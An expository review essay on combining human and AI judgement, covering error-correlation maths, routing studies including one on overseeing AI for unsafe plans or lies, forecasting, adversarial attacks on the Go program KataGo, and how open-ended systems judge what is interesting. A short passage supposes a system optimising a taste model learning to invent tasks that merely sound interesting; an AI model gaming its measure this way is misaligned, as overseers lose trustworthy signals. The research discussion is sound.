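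Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that a team of AI forecasts scored higher when it included a model whose forecasts differed from the rest. They gave five models 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025 and looked for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The sample is small, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

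### When a less accurate person helps

Now suppose that an AI system and a person both make unbiased estimates. Their errors have standard deviations σ_A and σ_H and a correlation of ρ. If the combined estimate gives the person a weight of w and the AI a weight of 1 − w, its variance is

V(w) = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H.

The person's estimate deserves some positive weight if a small increase in w from zero lowers this variance. The slope at w = 0 is 2σ_A(ρσ_H − σ_A), which is negative only if

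ρ < σ_A / σ_H.

The correlation therefore has to be smaller than the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H).

The table shows how much the best positive weight reduces the AI's variance.

| Person's error relative to the AI's | ρ must be below | Reduction if ρ = 0 | Reduction if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
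| Equal | 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 4% | None |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1% | None |

Above the threshold, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative. The person then makes the AI's errors in exaggerated form, so the AI should move its estimate away from the person's. This only works if someone knows the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's fairly accurately.

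Large numbers of people can make up for low individual accuracy. If 100 people each make errors that are typically ten times as large as the AI's, and all the errors are independent, their average is as accurate as the AI's judgement, and combining the two halves the error variance. But if the people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the reduction falls to about 8%.

These calculations assume that the correlation and both error sizes are known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI's predictions are. With full knowledge, the person could benefit from any information the AI adds. Without full knowledge, a guaranteed benefit is much easier to get when the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the correlation is positive, the AI's minimum accuracy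 and the person's own error both have to be large enough to offset the correlation.

Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between people and a GPT-5 model in predicting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, and found it was 0.22. When they told the model to reason as a contrarian, its squared error rose by about a quarter, but the correlation fell to −0.34 and the combined human and model prediction improved slightly.

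The reported error correlation on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, was 0.96. This figure should be treated with caution because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by always answering 50%. Errors on yes-or-no forecasts are also correlated almost automatically. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, since both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens.

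### Right-or-wrong answers need a tie-breaker

Averaging numerical estimates can improve accuracy even if nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. But averaging doesn't work when an AI labels a sentence accurate and a person labels it inaccurate. If the only information is that one source is right more often, the best rule is to follow that source every time, and the other adds nothing. To do better, a system needs some sign of which source is right in the particular case.

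Researchers often report the correlation between two sources' right-or-wrong results, which differs from the ρ in the formulas above. Two estimates can both count as wrong when one is too high and the other too low, yet their average may be very accurate. For right-or-wrong tasks, a more useful figure is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, because it is the most that people could add to the AI's score.

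### Three experiments

Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether people and AI together can achieve complementarity, meaning higher accuracy than either alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI fact-checking of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. People recruited online judged the same sentences, and their majority vote was the human answer. The combined system used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the human answer otherwise.

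*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of tasks to include specialist knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini. The main comparison used 952 test questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of the three studies. It covered 3,957 items from tasks relevant to overseeing AI, such as spotting unsafe plans or lies by a model. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people and compared groups of three with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

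| Study | AI alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (Claude) | 65.3% | 62.5% | On average, 0.3 points below the better source |

The second study's gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, too few to distinguish from chance. The average in the last row covers 260 configurations with both models. For each configuration, the researchers chose the routing rule that did best on the test data.

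People did supply independent information in the third study. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, compared with 0.60 for the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Claude's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Claude was wrong. This share would have been about 22% if their errors were independent, but even 12.7% would raise accuracy to 78.0% if a system always chose the correct answer when people and Claude disagreed.

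### Knowing when to ask

The first study succeeded because the AI's confidence showed where it needed help. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly. However, the same cutoff gave 90.3% in a later round with more practised raters.

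The potential gain was smaller in Xu and colleagues' study. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all questions, or roughly 29% of the AI's errors, so a system that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. But the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and no better than chance on the deception tasks. The best systems used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions.

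In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and AI were almost equally accurate, so there was more room for improvement. Claude's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker signal, at 64%. These signals weren't good enough to identify when people should overrule the AI without also replacing many correct answers.

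The type of question might be a better guide. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at recognising social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a model that selected which questions to send to a person. On the new tasks, the system did about as well as AI alone, so the patterns didn't transfer reliably.

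The selection of tasks also affects the results. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and excluded several because AI already got nearly everything right. This makes sense for studying how to combine judgements, but it means that 12.7% doesn't estimate how often people could correct AI in general. Most of the raters were not specialists, though, and experts might have corrected more errors.

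The form of the AI's help also matters. Jain and colleagues raised combined accuracy to 91.3% by showing raters the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw Claude's suggested answers were right on 20.6% of the items Claude got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to these two groups, so other differences may have contributed.

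Mixed results like these are common. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone.

### Letting a second person decide

The hybrid confirmation tree avoids having to estimate anyone's confidence. A person and a machine first decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose people are right with probability p, the machine with probability m, and all errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

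pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees. If p = 70% and m = 75%, the tree is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a vote among three people. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time, so letting people overrule the machine adds more errors than it corrects.

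Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on every dataset. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve each diagnosis could still benefit from the method.

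Studies reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. Adding AI to a group of people often improves on the group's accuracy, but adding people to a more accurate AI helps only if their errors differ enough from the AI's and there is a way to identify when to use their judgements.

### Forecasting near parity

Forecasting should be a good case for combining people and AI, because the best of each are now about equally accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. A team of all 274 programs was 12.08 points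 behind the professionals, so choosing good programs mattered more than adding more of them.

Other results are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI models are more likely to have matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, than to have overtaken them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the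 FutureEval comparison, in which people and programs competed in the same season.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends using superforecasters and AI together. The variance formula gives this some support. If the two are equally accurate, the best combination is a simple average, which has (1 + ρ)/2 of the error variance of either one alone, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ = 0.6, that is 80%. A head-to-head score doesn't measure ρ, so it can't show how much combining them would help.

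Adding a clearly weaker forecaster can still make a combined forecast more accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) added predictions from four language models to forecasts from markets, groups of people and statistical models. It measured error by Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). On 4,974 questions, the best language model had 24.94% more error than the existing forecasts, but the combination had 3.35% less error than those forecasts alone.

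In that study the AI was the weaker forecaster, but the same mathematics applies when humans are the weaker ones. The weaker forecaster can improve the stronger one's forecast if the gap between their forecasts predicts the direction of the stronger one's error. The language models made larger corrections where few people had taken part in a market or forecasting group. When a model saw the existing forecast before making its own, its contribution fell by about half. The models weren't the strongest available, and they couldn't search for news.

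By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best expert and the best model together predicted how well ventures would do no more accurately than the model alone. One possible reason for such a result is giving too much weight to the less accurate source. When the two sources' errors are independent, a simple average beats the AI only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

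People also contribute to AI forecasts indirectly, through prediction markets. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 human and AI forecasters reliably beat the price they had been given. An AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore be relying on the judgements of the traders who set the price.

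### Chess with engines

AI was once near parity with people at chess but is now far ahead. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov helped introduce a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill in deciding what to ask the machines and when to trust them. Today's systems for combining answers mostly lack that skill.

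Engines have since become much stronger than any person. In correspondence chess, where players can spend days analysing a move with engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. With so few decisive games, a person's contribution is hard to measure, but it is unlikely to be large.

People can still recognise some positions that chess engines misjudge, such as fortresses, where a player with far fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. A more varied set of programs can also judge some of these positions correctly. In 2023 Tom Zahavy and others at DeepMind trained a team of AlphaZero players to play in different styles. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including some that had long been hard for engines.

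### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Very high average accuracy doesn't rule out serious errors. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mostly through self-play and is normally far stronger than the best human players. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained another program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general.

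The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The same method worked against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

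Self-play trains a program on the positions that its own play tends to produce. If neither side exploits a weakness, training does little to correct it. A vote among a thousand copies of KataGo wouldn't help, because they would all misjudge the ring of stones in the same way.

A person could have corrected this error, since a good player can easily see the danger to the ring. But another program discovered how to exploit it. That program had the advantage of training specifically to defeat KataGo rather than to play good Go. People designed the search and decided to run it, but it then needed no human games or human judgements of individual moves.

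Finding a blind spot is also easier than removing it. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and others tested this defence and two others. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attacking programs beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

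## Where does an open-ended system get its sense of what is interesting?

Forecasts and Go moves eventually turn out to be good or bad, and a system can learn from the result. A choice of what to work on is harder to check. Being new and correct is not enough, since a program could go on proving sums like 1 + 1 = 2 forever. When people pose the problems, as they did for most of the AI proofs of 2026, they make this choice for the system. A system that explores without a fixed goal has to choose for itself, so it needs a standard for which new things are interesting enough to pursue.

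### New to whom?

Open-endedness is the ability of a system to keep producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, some artifact T′ further on is even harder to predict:

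E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. For t < t′ < T, this means

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and nothing after that is harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, the output stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

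Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but can't learn anything from them. An aerospace engineering student can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien that knows far more about aircraft would understand the designs but find nothing new in them.

The observer also determines which errors count. Suppose a camera films a bird feeder. Someone trying to predict which species will come next may keep learning for years, while someone trying to predict the exact position of every feather will see mostly noise. The definition therefore assumes an observer who already finds some features interesting and ignores others.

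Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers because they want systems whose discoveries are useful to people and safe. They count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, who could learn from its strategies and still be surprised by the next ones. They add that people find those strategies interesting largely because people invented the game. In a wider domain, the system needs a built-in substitute for the observer to guide it, and researchers have proposed several.

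### Rewarding whatever is different

The simplest substitute rewards a system for doing anything it hasn't done before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this approach, called novelty search, on small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm keeps a list of earlier behaviours and scores a new behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar ones, μ₁ to μ_k:

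ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)) / k.

The highest-scoring networks then produce slightly altered copies of themselves. In the main experiment, a behaviour was the place where the robot stopped. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k = 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that stops at 10 metres scores 7.5.

The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the exit. When the researchers rewarded robots for stopping near the exit, evolution solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for random selection. Novelty search solved it in 39, although its reward did not depend on the exit's location.

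This success depended largely on the maze's walls. A closed maze has a limited number of places to stop, and a robot has to learn to steer to reach the remaining ones. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could earn rewards indefinitely by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2 of 100. Mathematics and science are more like the open maze, since there is always another trivial variation to try.

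Novelty search also depends on people to specify which differences count. The specification doesn't have to be precise, since recording 200 points along each robot's route worked about as well as recording only the last. But when the researchers recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, which can be the same for robots in quite different places, novelty search solved the closed maze in 11 of 40 runs.

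### Rewarding progress in understanding

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a standard that gives credit only for differences an agent can learn from. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

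| Observations | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random noise on a screen | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Falling objects, before and after finding the law of gravity | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |

The dark room and the noise are both boring, because the agent can already predict the first and will never be able to predict the second. The noise contains the most information of the three in Shannon's sense, so Schmidhuber rejects Shannon information as an account of surprise. The falling objects are interesting only until the agent has learned the law. Schmidhuber considers data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn from data, whereas compression progress measures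 how fast the observer is learning it now.

This standard needs no human data, but it counts every saved bit equally. An agent might save as many bits by studying the creaks of one particular staircase as by studying a disease. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks it is given. Even if that is true, some explanations help far more than others, and we can't tell which ones from the number of bits saved.

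### Letting people choose

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, relied on people's choices instead. It showed each visitor a set of images generated by small neural networks. The visitor picked the ones they liked, the program made altered copies of the networks behind them, and the process repeated. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the vast majority of images that such networks can produce are uninterpretable blobs, yet visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including butterflies, cars and a well-known skull.

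The skull emerged after 74 generations of choices by people who weren't looking for a skull. They picked its ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, because they liked them. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether the same algorithm could find such images again if a program selected whatever looked most like the target. The program had ten times as many images per generation and up to 30,000 generations. In 20 attempts at each image, it never reproduced the skull or the butterfly. It reproduced an eye once, after 4,840 generations, whereas a visitor had evolved the original in 12.

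The early steps towards the eye look nothing like an eye, so a program that rewards resemblance to an eye discards them, and it would do so more reliably with a more accurate measure of resemblance.

But the comparison doesn't show that people are better at reaching a target. The researchers picked the skull after someone had found it, and they note that a person would also find it virtually impossible to evolve again from scratch. Picbreeder's visitors succeeded at the easier task of finding something interesting without specifying it in advance. They could do this because their taste led them to keep images worth building on.

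### Asking a model trained on human writing

People can't judge how interesting each step is in a search that runs for millions of steps, so Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used language models to do this in *OMNI*. The researchers reasoned that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on this writing should have learned something about what interests people.

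The OMNI paper tested the idea on agents that learn by trial and error. A baseline method picked tasks at random. A stronger one, the learning-progress method, favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. OMNI added a language model to the learning-progress method. The model proposed interesting tasks or, where there was a fixed list, marked the dull ones, which the agent then practised a thousand times less often.

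In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks made up of short instructions. AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, so GPT-4 invented them and wrote the code to check whether the agent succeeded. The table shows the median number of tasks learned.

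| Environment | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, concentrating on the interesting tasks even helped the agent learn more of the boring ones. In both Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version that used correct labels supplied by the researchers.

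These tests only required easy judgments about what is interesting, though. Almost anyone would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is not a new kind of achievement, and the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were dull. In the kitchen tests, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too hard, so part of OMNI's lead probably came from choosing feasible tasks.

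### Do models share people's taste in problems?

Mathematics is a harder test because people disagree about what is interesting. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and had 12 language models rate the same problems.

The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well. The squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. But most models gave a much narrower range of answers than people. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of ratings by how many points, on average, each rating would have to move to turn one set into the other. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points, while o3, an OpenAI model, differed from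 people by 21.9. Pooling o3 with three models from the French company Mistral reduced the difference to 9.1. The pooled models made up for one another's narrowness, much as using several models increases the variety of ideas.

The models also seemed to confuse interest with difficulty. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.47 for the average person and 0.9 or higher for reasoning models.

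For an exploring system, the most important result is that models that agreed with people about which human-written problems were interesting didn't necessarily agree with them about problems written by models. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and asked people to rate the rest. People found many of them interesting, with average scores of about 59 to 63. But the best correlation between models' and people's ratings was 0.34, which could be due to chance, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 for human-written problems (converted from squared correlations). The researchers suggest that machine-written problems are of a different kind, and a map based on the texts' meanings did place them in a separate region. The gap could also be because the human-written set included deliberate extremes, such as "What is 28 + 13?", which are easy to rank.

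### What mathematicians select

Ratings of competition problems are weak evidence of what mathematicians find interesting in research. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studied which results mathematicians single out. Its main source was Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathlib's contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, and the community gives some theorems names or puts them on lists of important theorems.

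Gangloff described each theorem by features such as the length of its statement and proof, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and the number of fields its proof draws on. He then tested how often each method ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field, which guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58.1% |
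| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 68.5% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 75.9% |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 78.3% |
| Those features and the language model | 81.3% |

A combination of criteria did better than any single one. Once the other features were known, how much later proofs used a theorem added nothing, so a system could make these judgements as soon as it had a proof. Much the same standards applied to the main results, the lists and the names, since a single set of weights on the features kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each. Tastes did not detectably differ between fields of mathematics, but they differed slightly between individual authors.

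Gangloff also tested whether this taste goes out of date. He fitted weights to papers from 2010 to 2018 and used them to predict which results authors would state in the introductions of 1,418 papers from November 2025 to August 2026. The old weights did as well as weights fitted to the new papers. This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn human taste once and keep using it for at least several years.

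However, someone had already chosen to prove and write up every theorem in these tests. Picking out the main result of a paper is much easier than deciding what the paper should be about. The method did much worse when Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 important results, for example by weakening them or restricting them to special cases. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice, and this advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant. An exploring system would face such choices constantly, because it could produce all the variants itself.

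Definitions were also hard to judge. Features known at the start ranked only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for later use, and nothing in a definition's form predicted how useful it would become. A good definition, such as that of a group in algebra, is valuable because of the theorems it later makes possible.

### Picbreeder without people

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Ten agents work at once. Each sees a sample of 100 published images and either chooses one to continue from or starts afresh. It then selects its favourites from sets of 15 for 20 generations before publishing one image. Another copy of the model rates the published images. The agents receive only a short description of the system, with no target.

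The agents found some recognisable images, including a car. Judging by eye, Earle and colleagues thought the human collection looked more evocative and diverse. People seemed to take bigger leaps, with one human lineage going from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car. The agents' car came from a bird-like shape by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

The researchers also scored each collection on how well it covered 1,824 everyday things and how widely its images varied in appearance and content. Higher scores are better.

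| Who selected the images | Everyday things | Variety of appearance | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Agents without assigned personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Agents with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Without assigned personalities, the agents produced more recognisable things than random choice did but hardly any more variety. Assigning personalities increased variety but also led to more nondescript and noisy images. Giving agents a longer memory of their own choices did not generally increase variety.

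People still shaped this search, although they set no objective. They designed the image-making networks and the controls, and they forced the agents to continue for 20 generations because the agents tended to publish quickly and stop. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) applies a similar method to art. Google's Gemini makes the selection at every step, but an artist writes the prompts that set its selection criteria and judges the final results.

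Systems with more practical uses usually have an explicit objective. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves computer programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, found a better bound for the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch another of the same size. Mishra and colleagues point out that such discoveries have depended on targets or search rules that people supplied. AlphaEvolve could test its results automatically, but people chose the kissing number as a problem worth studying.

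### Renewing taste, extending it or replacing it

Zhang and colleagues expect that any fixed model of human taste will eventually fail if a system optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system rewarded for tasks that a model rates as interesting may learn to invent tasks that merely sound interesting. They propose collecting new human judgements as often as necessary and retraining the model on them. The poor agreement about machine-written problems suggests their worry is realistic, since optimisation would push a system towards unfamiliar material.

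The definition of open-endedness gives another reason to keep collecting human judgments. People learn from each new artifact, so what is novel to them keeps changing, and a frozen model of their taste would keep recommending things they now find routine. But the model could also be trained on the same artifacts. People might then only need to check it occasionally, which would take far less of their time than Picbreeder did.

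Gangloff's results favour learning taste once and extending it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) makes a similar case for science as a whole. Its developers trained one model to predict which of two papers had more impact, using signals such as citations, and then used it to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model's ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of the comparison models. But citations reflect popularity as well as quality, and they show which existing ideas researchers valued. Neither study tests taste in a field that people can no longer follow.

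An AI could also judge what is interesting without human taste, for example by compression progress or usefulness. If definitions are valuable because of the theorems they make possible, a system that proves its own theorems could keep the definitions it uses most and drop the rest. Similarly, any system with goals in the world could value knowledge that helps it achieve them. The experiments don't suggest that this is impossible, but the tests of novelty search and learning progress show that a system using a simple standard of this kind can easily get stuck on trivial variations.

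People might not share the standards that such a system develops. The consistent tastes that Gangloff found all belong to human mathematicians, who have similar memory capacities and limited time to read. A long proof with no central idea may bore them because they can't hold it in their heads, but a system with a much larger memory might not have that difficulty. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could consider itself open-ended long after people could no longer learn from its output. By definition, it would then no longer be open-ended for human observers.

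## What do theories of collective innovation say about societies of people and AIs?

Human taste and knowledge developed in large populations whose members learned from one another. According to the collective brain theory, innovation depends on how large, connected and varied such a population is. If the theory is right, what AI could gain from people depends less on how clever individuals are than on whether people as a group add something that a population of AI systems lacks.

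### Innovation without geniuses

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that societies produce inventions much as networks of neurons produce thoughts, with no single member being essential. It describes three main sources of new ideas.

One source of innovation is serendipity. Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven after noticing that radar equipment had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Another is recombination, in which one person combines previously separate ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the idea of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. The third is incremental improvement. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs a commercial success.

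When several people make the same discovery at about the same time, it probably didn't depend on any one of them. However, Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on examples, because nobody has systematically analysed a random set of innovations.

According to theories of collective innovation, innovation is faster when people can learn from more others, copy more accurately, and vary more in what they try. Most variations make things worse, but people prefer to learn from whoever is successful, so the few improvements spread. Among 68 countries, those where people differ more in their values and beliefs tend to be more innovative, although this is only a correlation.

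*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later statement of the theory, adds that large leaps rarely come from reasoning about causes. This may be less true of AI systems, which can reason about a single problem for millions of tokens.

### Why numbers could matter

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives a mathematical reason why population size matters. In the model, N learners in each generation all try to copy the best basket maker. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few may do better. Henrich assumes that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak is α below the teacher's skill, and its spread is β.

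The best of N draws from this distribution is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak. The best learner becomes the next teacher, so the expected change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The average skill changes at the same rate. Skill grows only if N is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577).

The table shows this threshold for skills of different difficulty, and the change per generation in two populations, measured in units of β.

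| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 800 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| 7 | 620 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| 8 | 1,700 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| 9 | 4,500 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

A fall in population can therefore cause people to lose difficult skills while they keep improving at easier ones. Henrich used this to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians but put N at 800 to 1,000, because men and women had different skills, and children and older people weren't learning new ones.

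### The dispute over Tasmania

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and the example. According to the paper, the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which take little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make.

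They also object that the model requires learners to find and copy the best person. In their simulations, population size had no effect if children learned only from their parents or if everyone copied the most common behaviour. They found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Only two supported an effect of population size.

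Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a share p of the time, the change per generation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Progress is slower, but the threshold is the same unless p is zero. They also objected that many of the negative studies counted only each group's members, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information, some of whom may belong to neighbouring groups. They left the case of Tasmania to a separate paper.

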